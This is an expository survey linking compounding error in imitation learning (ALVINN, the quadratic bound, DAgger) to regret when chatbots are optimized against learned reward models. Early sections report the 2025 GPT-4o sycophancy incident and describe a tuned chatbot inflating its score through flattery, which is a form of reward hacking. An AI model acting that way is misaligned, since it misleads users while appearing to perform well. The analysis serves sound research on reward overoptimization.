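# Compounding error in imitation learning as a precedent for regret under learned reward models

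## Policies, learned rewards and the data on which error is measured

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to tune chatbots, uses human judgments instead. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns a score that predicts their choices, and further training makes the chatbot favor high-scoring answers. Both methods can fail in a way that a test on the training data does not reveal, because the finished system produces situations or outputs that are rare in that data. Researchers first analyzed this failure in imitation learning, and their results are a natural precedent for studying how much performance may be lost by optimizing a learned score.

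A self-steering van shows the first kind of failure. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a small neural network to turn a 30-by-32-pixel camera image into a steering direction, using about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour. The person drove well, keeping to the middle of the road, but Pomerleau pointed out that a network trained on such a drive alone would have no examples of how to get back to the middle from the edge. Its predictions might match the driver's on every image from the drive. But if it wandered a meter to the right while steering for itself, the camera would deliver images of a kind the drive did not include, and the training would not determine how the network steered on them. Pomerleau therefore added artificially shifted images to the training data.

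A scorer trained on ordinary chatbot answers can predict people's verdicts well by giving credit for friendliness, because in those answers a friendly tone mostly comes with real help. A chatbot tuned to maximize that score may end up giving answers far more ingratiating than any in the training comparisons, so that its score keeps rising while its answers become no more helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a partly similar case. An update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, although the offline evaluations had generally looked good. The company began to withdraw it three days later. However, the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can themselves favor agreeable answers, so some of the fault probably lay in the labels rather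 than in any departure from the training data.

### States, policies and what they cost

A *state* is the information available when the system makes a decision. For the van, it is a camera image. An *action* is what the system does in that state, such as steering slightly left. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "always steer toward the center of the lane" is a policy that puts all the probability on one action in each state. The *horizon* T is the number of decisions in one episode. Pomerleau's network processed 25 images a second, so a 40-second drive has T = 1,000.

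Grading a policy requires costs or rewards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give each action in each state a cost between 0 and 1 and add up the costs over the episode. If a step costs 1 when a wheel is over the line and 0 otherwise, a van that spends 3% of a 1,000-step drive over the line has a *total cost* of 30. *Total reward* is the sum of rewards over the episode. If each step inside the lane earns one point, the same van has a total reward of 970. The examples here use costs for the van and rewards for the chatbot.

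The *state distribution* d_π is how often each state occurs when policy π acts, averaged over the steps of an episode. For a careful driver it puts nearly all its weight on images with the lane centered; for a tired one it spreads out toward the verge. With c_π(s) for the expected cost of π's action in state s, the total cost is

J(π) = T · E[c_π(s)], with s drawn from d_π.

The formula looks harmless, but π enters it twice. The policy picks the actions, and through d_π it also determines which states count.

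The *expert* is the policy that supplied the demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that it can be any policy and need not be optimal, so a commuter with a clean driving record would qualify. They measure performance by reward and write H for the horizon.

For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, so T equals 1. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action instead, T is the length of the response in tokens. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines the remaining terms, which belong mostly to this setting. The *true reward* r*(x, y) is the actual quality of response y to prompt x, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. The *reward model* r̂(x, y) is a learned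 estimate of the true reward, such as a network that gives the proof a score of 0.9. The *reference policy* π_ref is the policy that produced the reward model's training responses and from which optimization starts. It is usually a chatbot just before preference tuning.

The *comparator* π* is the reference policy for measuring performance. For the van it is the human driver, and for the chatbot it is perhaps the best policy that the data could support. *Regret* is the comparator's true performance minus that of the learned policy. If the comparator's answers average 0.8 under r* and the tuned chatbot's average 0.7, the regret is 0.1, regardless of their scores under r̂. With costs, regret is the learned policy's cost minus the comparator's, so a van with total cost 30 has a regret of 25 against a driver with total cost 5.

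### How each policy comes about

In behavior cloning, an expert performs the task while a recorder stores pairs of state and action. Supervised learning then searches a class of policies for the one that best predicts the recorded actions. A common measure of fit is the *disagreement rate* ε, the average per-step probability, on the expert's states, that the learner picks a different action from the expert. Once the learned policy is deployed, each new state depends on actions that the policy itself has taken.

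RLHF has one step more:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers turns a general language model into π_ref. (This is behavior cloning again, with text in place of steering.)
2. For each of many prompts, π_ref produces two responses, and a person marks the better one.
3. Supervised learning fits r̂ to these marks.
4. An optimization algorithm changes the policy so that its responses score higher under r̂.

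For a sense of what a preference label contains, Liu, Shi and Sun take one from a public dataset named PRISM. To a question about who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second. The third step usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of such choices, in which the probability that response a beats response b is

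P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)])).

A response whose reward is one point higher than another's thus has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. Fitting selects the r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding five points to every response to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. Comparing r̂ with r* therefore requires a common zero.

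In the fourth step, most systems maximize r̂ minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from π_ref. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's own responses, and it grows as the policy moves away from π_ref. Best-of-N sampling is an alternative that requires no further training. It draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

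### One distribution for the error, another for the bill

Ross and colleagues put the trouble with behavior cloning into two expressions. Let ℓ(s, π) be the loss for failing to match the expert in state s. Behavior cloning minimizes

E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from the expert's distribution d_π*,

while the quantity that matters on the road is

E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from the learner's own distribution d_π.

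Learned rewards resemble policies learned by imitation in that error is measured under one distribution while performance matters under another. A reward model is usually judged by its *reward-model error* ε_RM, the root mean squared difference between r̂ and r* on outputs of the reference policy. Users, however, receive outputs of the optimized policy. The question is how much can be inferred about performance on those outputs from error measured on the reference policy's outputs.

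Statisticians call a version of this problem *covariate shift*, where the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training inputs but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in age and background although the same symptoms point to the same disease. The definition fits both pipelines, because the expert would steer the same way at the edge of the road whoever drove there, and a response is equally good whichever policy wrote it. It does not cover skewed thumbs-up clicks, where the error is in the labels.

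The van and the chatbot differ from the hospital in that the learner's own behavior causes the shift, whereas a diagnostic model does not change a hospital's patients. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from a human driver that the previous action almost always predicts the next one. If the car brakes once by mistake, that action becomes the input for its next decision, and it brakes again. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction for language models between overfitting, in the classical sense, and overoptimization, in which true quality falls as the learned score rises. It attributes overoptimization to a dataset that does not cover all the alternatives, so that a policy can drift into a region where the reward model is inaccurate.

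This also complicates importance weighting, the textbook correction. Importance weighting multiplies each training example by how much more common its input is in use than in the data, so that the weighted average error is an unbiased estimate of the error in use. But computing the weights requires knowing the inputs in use, which depend on the policy that has not yet been trained. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem.

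### Two change-of-measure inequalities

Write p for the distribution under which someone measured the error, q for the distribution in use, and e(z) ≥ 0 for the error at a point z, which may be a state or a response. The *density ratio* w(z) = q(z)/p(z) is how many times more often z occurs in use than in the data. Since q = p·w, the average error in use is

E_q[e] = Σ q(z) e(z) = Σ p(z) w(z) e(z).

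Suppose first that the ratio never exceeds some number C_∞. Replacing w by C_∞ in the sum can only increase it, so

E_q[e] ≤ C_∞ · E_p[e].

The average error grows by at most the factor C_∞. The second inequality comes from Cauchy-Schwarz, which bounds a sum of products by the product of the root sums of squares. Apply it to the factors √p·w and √p·e:

With w = q/p, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the expected error under q in terms of the mean squared error under p: E_q[e] ≤ √(Σ p w²) · √(Σ p e²) = √(C · E_p[e²]), where C = Σ p w² = Σ q w = E_q[w].

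Here C is the average density ratio under the new distribution. Both C_∞ and C are called the *coverage coefficient*; C_∞ is the uniform version and C is the average version. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so C ≤ C_∞, and both equal 1 when the two distributions are the same. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, note that C − 1 is the χ²-divergence, a standard distance-like measure between distributions. Some papers define that divergence with a factor of one half, which makes C equal to 1 plus twice the divergence.

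For the van, p and q are d_π* and d_π, and e is the probability of disagreeing with the expert. For the chatbot, p and q are π_ref and the tuned policy, e is |r̂ − r*|, and the second inequality bounds the average of e by √C · ε_RM. Neither inequality alone bounds total cost or regret. Further argument leads to a bound quadratic in the horizon for copied policies and to regret bounds that contain C for learned rewards.

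For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, π_ref flatters in 1% of its answers, and the tuned policy flatters in 50% of its own. Suppose also that tuning doesn't change the mix of answers among those that flatter or among those that don't.

| Kind of answer | Share under π_ref | Share under tuned policy | Density ratio | Reward-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 0.505 | 0.1 |
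| Flattering | 1% | 50% | 50 | 0.6 |

On the reference policy's outputs, the average error is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.105, and the mean squared error is 0.0135, which makes ε_RM about 0.116. The reward model looks decent by either measure, but its average error under the tuned policy is 0.35. The first inequality gives a bound of 50 × 0.105 = 5.25, which is uninformative because the scale ends at 1. In the second, C is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.505, or about 25.3, so the bound is √(25.3 × 0.0135) ≈ 0.58, which is still informative although it is about two thirds higher than the actual error of 0.35.

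The first inequality can also give the tighter bound. Suppose a van is off-center in 2% of the states the expert visits and 4% of those the learned policy visits, and the policy disagrees with the expert half the time when the van is off-center and never otherwise. The disagreement rate then doubles from 0.01 on the expert's states to 0.02 on the policy's own. The first inequality, with C_∞ = 2, gives exactly 0.02, while the second gives about 0.07. The square root makes the second bound loose when errors are small and the shift is mild.

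### When the ratio is infinite

If we change one entry in the table so that π_ref never flatters, the measured error is 0.1 however the reward model scores flattery, because flattering answers contribute nothing to the average. Under the tuned policy, the error may be anything from 0.05 to 0.55. The density ratio for flattering answers is one half divided by zero, so both coefficients are infinite and both inequalities hold but give no useful bound. More data from π_ref would not help, since it would contain no flattering answers. Spencer and colleagues single out the same case as the hard one in imitation learning, because demonstrations hold no information about how to recover in states the demonstrator never visits.

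An infinite maximum ratio is less serious when the average ratio is finite. Liu, Fan and colleagues give an example in which the data are uniform between 0 and 1 and the inputs in use have density −log x. The ratio grows without limit near zero, so C_∞ is infinite and the first inequality gives no useful bound. The average ratio over the inputs in use is the integral of (log x)², which is 2, so the second inequality adds only a factor of √2.

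Language models normally give every response some positive probability, so the ratio is seldom infinite, but a very large ratio does comparable harm. If π_ref produces a certain response once in a million draws, and the reward model is wrong by one point on that response and right everywhere else, then ε_RM is 0.001. A hundred thousand comparisons would probably not include that response. If optimization leads the policy to produce only that response, C is a million and the bound is √(1,000,000 × 0.000001) = 1. The actual error is also 1, so the Cauchy-Schwarz step is tight in this case.

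Whether these coefficients can be computed in practice depends on the setting. For a tuned chatbot with known output probabilities, one can sample responses and average the ratio of the two models' probabilities, though a few enormous ratios can make that average unreliable. For the van, Ross and colleagues assume the dynamics are unknown and complex, so one can sample d_π by driving but cannot write it down. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the tail of the density ratio between the distribution behind a training corpus and the model that learned from it, meaning the share of responses for which the ratio reaches some level N. They point out that this share cannot in general be estimated, because the density of the data is unknown.

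## 1989 to 2010: copying an expert and the quadratic bound

The first version of Pomerleau's driving network learned from computer-drawn roads and had no human driver to copy. *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network; Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that took in a camera image and an 8-by-32 image from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions from a sharp left to a sharp right. It was trained on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the center of the road a little way ahead. The program that drew the roads had nearly 200 settings, including the van's position relative to the center, so the network saw views from a badly placed van along with the steering that would correct its position.

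After 40 passes through these images, the network came within two steering units of the right answer on about 90% of new simulated roads. It could stay on a simulated road for several miles, and it drove the real van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through woods on the Carnegie Mellon campus.

However, drawing the images took about six hours of computer time, and a network trained on gentle bends performed poorly on sharp ones. Pomerleau wanted to train on real driving instead, but he had already warned in the 1989 paper that accurate driving alone would not teach the network how to recover from a mistake.

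In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau generated the missing off-center images in software. The program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, so one image from the middle of the road yielded 14 more from positions up to 1.75 meters off center. It shifted nearby parts of the scene further than distant parts to keep the perspective right, and it adjusted the driver's steering direction to account for the displacement. The 15 images then replaced 15 older ones in a working set of 200. Ten of the replaced images were those the network already predicted best, which kept it from forgetting how to handle curves during a long straight stretch.

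Shifting the camera images changes the training distribution to include states that the learner will reach but the driver does not. This requires knowing what the camera would show from the new position and how a competent driver would steer there. On a road, simple geometry supplies both. But the shifts covered only sideways displacement, and for many tasks nobody can specify what the learner would observe after a mistake or how it should recover.

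### The theorem and its proof

Two decades later, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a policy can lose when it learns from correct behavior alone. Their theorem counts costs. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner's disagreement rate on the expert's states is ε. Then

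J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The theorem holds however the environment responds to actions and whatever the learner does in states the expert never visits. It also holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1, so the person training the policy need not know the task's costs.

If the expert and the learner drive identical vans through identical traffic, with the same random events, their drives are the same until the learner first does something the expert would not have done. The proof of the quadratic bound takes an upper limit on the chance that this first difference occurs at each step, multiplies it by an upper limit on the damage that can follow, and adds up the products.

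Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the state the expert occupies at step t. The disagreement rate ε is the average of these over the episode, so they add up to Tε. Now write p_{t−1} for the probability that the learner gets through the first t − 1 steps without a mistake, and e_t for the probability that it then makes one at step t. As Attia and Dayan (2018) show in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, where they reproduce the original proof, the expert's states at step t are a mixture. Some lie on drives where the learner would have made no mistake so far, and the rest lie on drives where it would already have gone wrong. If e′_t is the disagreement rate on the rest, then

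ε_t = p_{t−1}·e_t + (1 − p_{t−1})·e′_t.

The last term cannot be negative. The chance of a first mistake at step t, which is p_{t−1}·e_t, is therefore at most ε_t.

Before that first mistake, the two vans have run up the same costs. From step t onward there are T − t + 1 steps left, on each of which the learner pays at most 1 and the expert pays at least 0. So a first mistake at step t adds at most T − t + 1 to the total, which is never more than T. Summing over all the steps at which the first mistake might come gives

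J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ ε_t·(T − t + 1) ≤ T·Σ ε_t = T·Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T is the number of steps on which the learner can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps a mistake can affect. The last inequality is loose because it treats every mistake as though it came on the first step. If the learner is equally likely to disagree with the expert at every step, the sum before that inequality equals εT(T + 1)/2, or about half the bound.

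The second factor of T also depends on how the task penalizes mistakes. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) analyzes tasks that only succeed or fail at the end. A deviation then adds a loss of 1 only once, at the final step, and the same argument gives a bound of Tε. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, has this form if only the answer counts. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) constructs a task where each of T steps goes wrong independently with probability p, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. The final answer is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T. For 100 steps and p = 0.001, this is 9.5%, just under Tp, which is 10%.

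Syed and Schapire reached the quadratic bound at about the same time in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, with a shorter proof that counts rewards instead of costs. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability at most ε at each step, then at most a fraction Tε of the expert's episodes contain any disagreement, and the learner can lose at most T in each episode.

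They also allowed for an expert who acts partly at random, which Ross and Bagnell did not, but the guarantee is then much weaker. The loss is at most 2√ε·T² when rewards run from 0 to 1. With a random expert, disagreement does not necessarily mean error. If the expert tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes, a learner that always takes the left one disagrees half the time and loses nothing. In another task, the same disagreement rate could lose much of the reward. For T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 1 for a deterministic expert and 200 for a random one. The second bound is useless because an episode can lose at most 100.

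### Tasks that reach the bound

Ross and Bagnell gave an example to show that their upper bound is close to the worst that can happen. Sokolov (2018) works through it in a set of lecture slides, *Behavioral Cloning*. The example has three states. The expert starts in the first, moves to the second and stays there at no cost, so it spends one step in the first state, T − 1 steps in the second and none in the third. The learner copies the expert perfectly in the second state. In the first, it takes the wrong action with probability εT, and if it does, it incurs a cost of 1 on every step of the episode.

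On the expert's data, this learner errs only in the first state, with probability εT. That state makes up 1/T of the data, so the disagreement rate is εT × 1/T = ε. But the learner's expected cost is εT × T = T²ε, which equals the bound. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it matches the expert on 99.9% of the recorded steps but fails completely in one episode out of ten. The disagreement rate is misleading because it weights all steps equally, while all the error falls on the step where a mistake does the most harm.

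Kääriäinen had found quadratic growth in a different setting four years earlier, in the talk *Lower bounds for reductions* at TTI-Chicago's *Atomic Learning Workshop* (2006). The task is to predict a sequence of binary labels, which in Sokolov's version are all the same. A classifier predicts each label from the one before it, repeating the previous label with probability 1 − ε and switching with probability ε. Its error rate is ε in training, where it always receives the correct previous label, but in use it receives its own previous output. After switching to the wrong label, it keeps repeating that label until a second error switches it back.

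After t predictions the current label is wrong with probability ½[1 − (1 − 2ε)^t]. Adding this up for t from 1 to T gives the expected number of mistakes, in the form that Ross and colleagues quote:

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2.

For small ε this is close to εT(T + 1)/2, so it grows with the square of T. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 it is about 4.7 mistakes, rather than the 0.1 one might expect from an error rate of one in a thousand. Growth slows on very long sequences, because a classifier that has switched many times is wrong about half the time and cannot do worse than that on average.

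Sokolov points out that machine translation systems commonly train the same way, predicting each word from the correct previous words, a method called "teacher forcing". Some researchers suspect that the resulting mismatch between training and use contributes to hallucinated translations.

A cliff path makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose the expert walks 100 steps along the edge and never falls. The learner puts a foot wrong with probability ε at each step, independently of the others, and after a fall it pays 1 on that step and on every later one. The expected cost at step t is the probability that it has fallen by then, 1 − (1 − ε)^t, so the total is

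Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t] = T − (1 − ε)·[1 − (1 − ε)^T] / ε.

For ε = 0.001 this comes to about 4.9. The bound is 10, and the total would be 0.1 if each mistake added cost only on the step where it happened. About 90.5% of walks have no cost and the other 9.5% have an average cost of 51, so someone who watched only five or six walks would probably see no mistakes.

| Expected cost | T = 100, ε = 0.001 | T = 100, ε = 0.0001 | T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 |
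|---|---|---|---|
| Each mistake costs one step | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Kääriäinen's sequence | 4.7 | 0.50 | 284 |
| Cliff | 4.9 | 0.50 | 368 |
| Three states (equal to the bound T²ε) | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

Making the learner ten times as accurate cuts the cost on the cliff roughly tenfold, from 4.9 to 0.50, whereas lengthening the path tenfold instead raises it 75-fold. At that length, the bound is 1,000, which is the maximum possible cost of a 1,000-step episode, so it no longer rules anything out.

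### What accuracy on the expert's states guarantees

Under the theorem's assumptions, a low error rate on the expert's data limits how badly a policy can perform, although accounts of compounding error often give the opposite impression. With T fixed, the bound on the extra cost shrinks in proportion to ε, so the extra cost falls to zero as ε does. The guarantee is loose and weakens quickly as the horizon grows, but it needs no data beyond the demonstrations.

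The theorem holds even where both change-of-measure inequalities fail. In the three-state example, the third state never occurs in the expert's data but does occur when the learner acts, so the density ratio is infinite. The theorem still limits the cost to 10, because the learner can reach unfamiliar states only by first making a mistake in a familiar one, and the demonstrations can be used to measure how often that happens. After that mistake, the learner's cost is at most 1 per step, whatever it does.

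Some of the confusion comes from a changed subscript in Spencer and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, which measures ε on the states the learner visits. They credit this version to Ross and colleagues, who measure ε on the expert's states, as does *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The restated inequality is also true, since no single disagreement can add more than T to the cost. But using it requires letting the learner act and then finding out what the expert would have done in each state the learner reached, and behavior cloning doesn't provide that information. A reader who knew only this version could easily conclude that error on the demonstrations has no bearing on performance. The change was probably a slip, because a later theorem in Spencer and colleagues' paper measures error on expert data and keeps the T²ε term.

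Attia and Dayan define J as total reward in their main text but treat it as a cost in their proof. The theorem makes sense only if J is a cost, because if J were reward, the inequality would limit how *well* the learner can do.

The bound is loose in practice. For the van's 40-second drive, where T = 1,000, it is informative only if ε is below 0.001. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 10 over the drive, ε must be no more than 0.00001, or one disagreement in 100,000 images. A driver would need more than an hour to produce that many images at 25 a second, and a tester would need several times as many to estimate so small an error with any confidence.

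Pomerleau's network was far less accurate than that. It missed the right direction by more than two units on about 10% of new simulated images. If we treat that as its disagreement rate (only a rough comparison, since the images did not come from an expert's drive), T²ε is 100,000 on a scale with a maximum of 1,000. Yet the same network steered along a simulated road for miles. A slightly wrong turn barely moves a slow van, and the network can correct it at the next image. The network had also trained on off-center views, so there was no particular reason to expect it to get worse as it drifted.

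*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear predictor that did much worse when it learned to steer a car in a video game from a person's play. It failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of further demonstration fixed this. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the predictor's error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data. Bagnell attributes the failures to the sequence in the theorem's worst case, in which a small steering error brings an unfamiliar image, which makes another error more likely. He also suggests reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long the consequences of one mistake can last, instead of the literal number of decisions. That would help explain why a van that recovers within a few images can tolerate far more error than the theorem seems to allow.

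The three-state example attains T²ε exactly, so no one can prove a smaller general bound from T and ε alone. Any improvement must use something else, such as the different measure of error in analyses from 2024 onward, or the expert's advice about states the learner itself reaches, which the DAgger algorithm collects. Such advice could help with Kääriäinen's sequence, where an expert who took over after a wrong label would get the next one right. It could not undo a fall in the cliff example, because the expert could not climb back up either.

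## 2010 to 2014: asking the expert about the learner's own states

If the learner steered the van to the edge of the road, a driver could easily show it what to do there. In the 2010 paper that proved the quadratic bound, Ross and Bagnell also proposed two training methods based on this idea. In both, control passes gradually from the expert to the learner, and the expert shows what to do in the states that result.

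### One policy per step, or a slowly changing mixture

*Forward Training* learns a separate policy for each step of the episode. The first policy imitates the expert's opening decisions in the usual way. For each later step k, as Bagnell describes it, the k − 1 policies already learned drive first, then the expert takes over, and the k-th policy learns from the expert's action at that step. Each policy therefore trains on the same distribution of states in which it will later act, so the density ratio is 1 and there is no covariate shift. If the early policies tend to drift right, the later ones learn from the expert's corrections on images from the right of the lane.

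The method's drawback is that it needs 1,000 policies for the van's 40-second drive, and each can be trained only after all the earlier ones. At 100 runs per policy, that makes 100,000 runs. Stopping training halfway would leave the van with no policy for the second half of the drive, and the method does not work for a task of unknown length.

*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) uses one mixture of policies for all steps. At first the expert, π_0, makes every decision. In round n, a new policy π̂_n learns to copy the expert on the states that the current mixture visits, and then takes over part of the expert's share:

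π_n = π_{n−1} + α(1 − α)^{n−1} · (π̂_n − π_0).

A random draw at each step decides which member of the mixture acts. After n rounds, the expert still acts with probability (1 − α)^n. When training ends, the program removes the expert and scales up the other members' probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The guarantee for SMILe requires α on the order of 1/T² and about T² log T rounds. For T = 1,000, that means an α of around 0.000001 and several million rounds. The experiments were far outside that range, with α = 0.1 and 20 rounds. With those settings, the oldest policy has the largest share of the mixture, 0.1/(1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 11%, and it learned only from states that the expert visited. About one in nine of the finished controller's decisions therefore comes from plain behavior cloning. Ross and colleagues objected that some policies in such a mixture are worse than others and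 that the controller may be unstable.

### The DAgger loop

Their own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), produces a single ordinary policy that works at every step. It runs as follows:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. In round i, run full episodes with the mixture π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, where π̂_i is the current policy.
3. For every state that comes up, record the action the expert would take there, whether or not the expert was in control.
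4. Add these pairs to the dataset, which keeps everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole dataset by supervised learning.
6. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

If the van veers toward the right-hand verge while π̂_i is steering, the expert turns the wheel left. The program records the left turn as the correct action for that image but does not apply it, so the van continues toward the verge and the expert labels the next image too. One bad run therefore produces many examples of how to recover. The older data stay in the training set so that the next policy can still drive when nothing has gone wrong. Researchers have since applied the same loop to agents built on language models. Refitting a reward model on the current policy's outputs follows a similar pattern, with human judgments in place of expert actions.

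The mixing weight β_i is the probability that the expert, rather than the current policy, controls each step of round i. Usually β_1 = 1, which makes the first round an ordinary demonstration. β can then shrink by a constant factor each round or drop straight to zero. Early policies make many mistakes, and occasional help from the expert keeps them from filling the dataset with states that better policies will never reach. The theory requires only that the average β go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

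But even a small β changes which states occur. At β = 0.01, the expert makes about ten of the decisions in a 1,000-step drive, and the chance that the learner completes the drive without help is about 1 in 23,000. The states in the data begin to resemble those the policy would reach unaided only when β falls well below 1/T.

### A bound that grows linearly with the horizon

Here ε_π is the rate at which a policy π disagrees with the expert on the states π visits, whereas the ε in the quadratic bound is measured on the states the expert visits. Each step again has a cost between 0 and 1.

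Suppose the system takes action a in state s at step t and the expert makes every later decision. The *cost-to-go* Q*_t(s, a) is the expected total cost from step t to the end of that episode. The *recoverability constant* u is the most that a single wrong action can add to total cost if the expert acts from then on. In symbols,

Q*_t(s, a) − Q*_t(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a, every step t and every state s that π can reach at that step. Ross and colleagues proved that

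J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_π.

For the proof, imagine a series of drives. In the first, the learner makes all T decisions. In the next, the learner makes all but the last, which the expert makes. The expert takes over one step earlier each time, until the final drive belongs entirely to the expert. Let π_{1:t} be the policy under which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Then π_{1:T} is the learner, π_{1:0} is the expert, and the difference between their costs is the sum of the differences between neighboring drives:

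J(π) − J(π*) = Σ [J(π_{1:t}) − J(π_{1:t−1})], with t running from 1 to T.

Two neighboring drives differ only in who makes decision t. In both, the learner makes every earlier decision and the expert makes every later one. Both therefore reach step t with the learner's distribution of states, and their costs differ by the average of Q*_t(s, π(s)) − Q*_t(s, π*(s)) over that distribution. The difference in Q*_t is zero where the learner and expert agree and at most u where they disagree, so the average is at most u times the probability of disagreement at step t. Those probabilities add up to Tε_π over the T steps, so the total difference in cost is at most uTε_π.

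ε_π also covers the states after a first mistake, so the proof need not assume the worst about them and can count, for each mistake, only the damage that an expert could not undo.

If a wrong turn puts the van over the line for at most three images before a good driver brings it back, then u = 3. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 10 over 1,000 steps, ε_π must be no more than about 0.0033, or one disagreement in 300 images. The quadratic bound required one in 100,000. If the effect of a mistake instead fades by 10% with each step that the expert drives, the total damage is roughly 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which stays below 10 however long the episode lasts.

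On the cliff path, by contrast, even an expert cannot undo a fall, so u equals T and the bound is again quadratic in T, at T²ε_π. Later lower bounds show that interaction with the expert cannot help much in the worst tasks of this kind.

A linear bound does not make any particular policy better. In Kääriäinen's label sequence, u = 1 because a wrong label does not stop an expert from getting the next one right. The classifier's 4.7 mistakes in 100 predictions are an error rate of 0.047 on its own inputs, so uTε_π is also 4.7. The number of mistakes still grows quadratically because ε_π itself grows with T. This growth goes away only if training includes examples in which the previous label is wrong and the expert supplies the right next one. DAgger collects such examples.

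### Why some policy does well on its own states

Training cannot minimize ε_π directly, because each new policy learns from states that earlier policies visited and then visits somewhat different ones itself. Forward Training avoids this problem by fixing the policy for each time step before training the next. DAgger changes the behavior at every step in every round, so a different argument is needed to show that it produces a good policy.

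Ross and colleagues found that argument in *online learning*, the study of decisions made over many rounds. In each round, the learner commits to a choice and only then sees the loss for each possible choice. *Online regret* is the learner's average loss over the rounds minus the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. It differs from the regret that compares a finished policy with an expert. For a *no-regret learner*, online regret shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an opponent chooses the losses.

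In DAgger, the choice in round i is the policy π̂_i, and that policy's own driving determines the scoring. With β equal to zero, the loss of any policy π in round i is

ℓ_i(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the states that π̂_i visits.

The guarantee covers scoring by an opponent, so it also covers scoring that depends on the learner's own last choice. Let γ_N be the online regret after N rounds, and let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy on all the states from those rounds. Since the smallest of N numbers cannot exceed their average,

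min ℓ_i(π̂_i) ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

The left-hand side is the loss of some policy in the sequence on its own states. If the loss is never smaller than the probability of disagreement, the linear bound applies to that policy, and its extra cost is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N). For example, suppose the policies average a loss of 0.012 over 20 rounds, and the best single policy would have averaged 0.010. Then at least one of the 20 has a loss of 0.012 or less on its own states, and with u = 3 and T = 1,000, its extra cost is at most 36.

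DAgger needs no separate online algorithm, because training on all the data so far is already an online method. Online-learning researchers call it Follow-the-Leader because it picks the policy that would have done best in the rounds so far. According to Bagnell, either the supervised learning problem must become too hard to solve, or one of the policies must come to match the teacher.

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one drawn at random and used for a whole episode, but not necessarily the last policy. Bagnell finds that keeping the last one is often good enough in practice.

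The theory also assumes many rounds. The online regret becomes negligible after about uT rounds, or 3,000 in the van example, assuming unlimited driving in each round. With only a few drives per round, the proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds, or 9 million. In the experiments, 20 rounds were enough to show large gains.

### Two video games and a handwriting test

Bagnell's example of a failing linear predictor came from the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. A linear controller learned to steer from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen, making five decisions a second. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 labeled images, and each method ran for 20 rounds.

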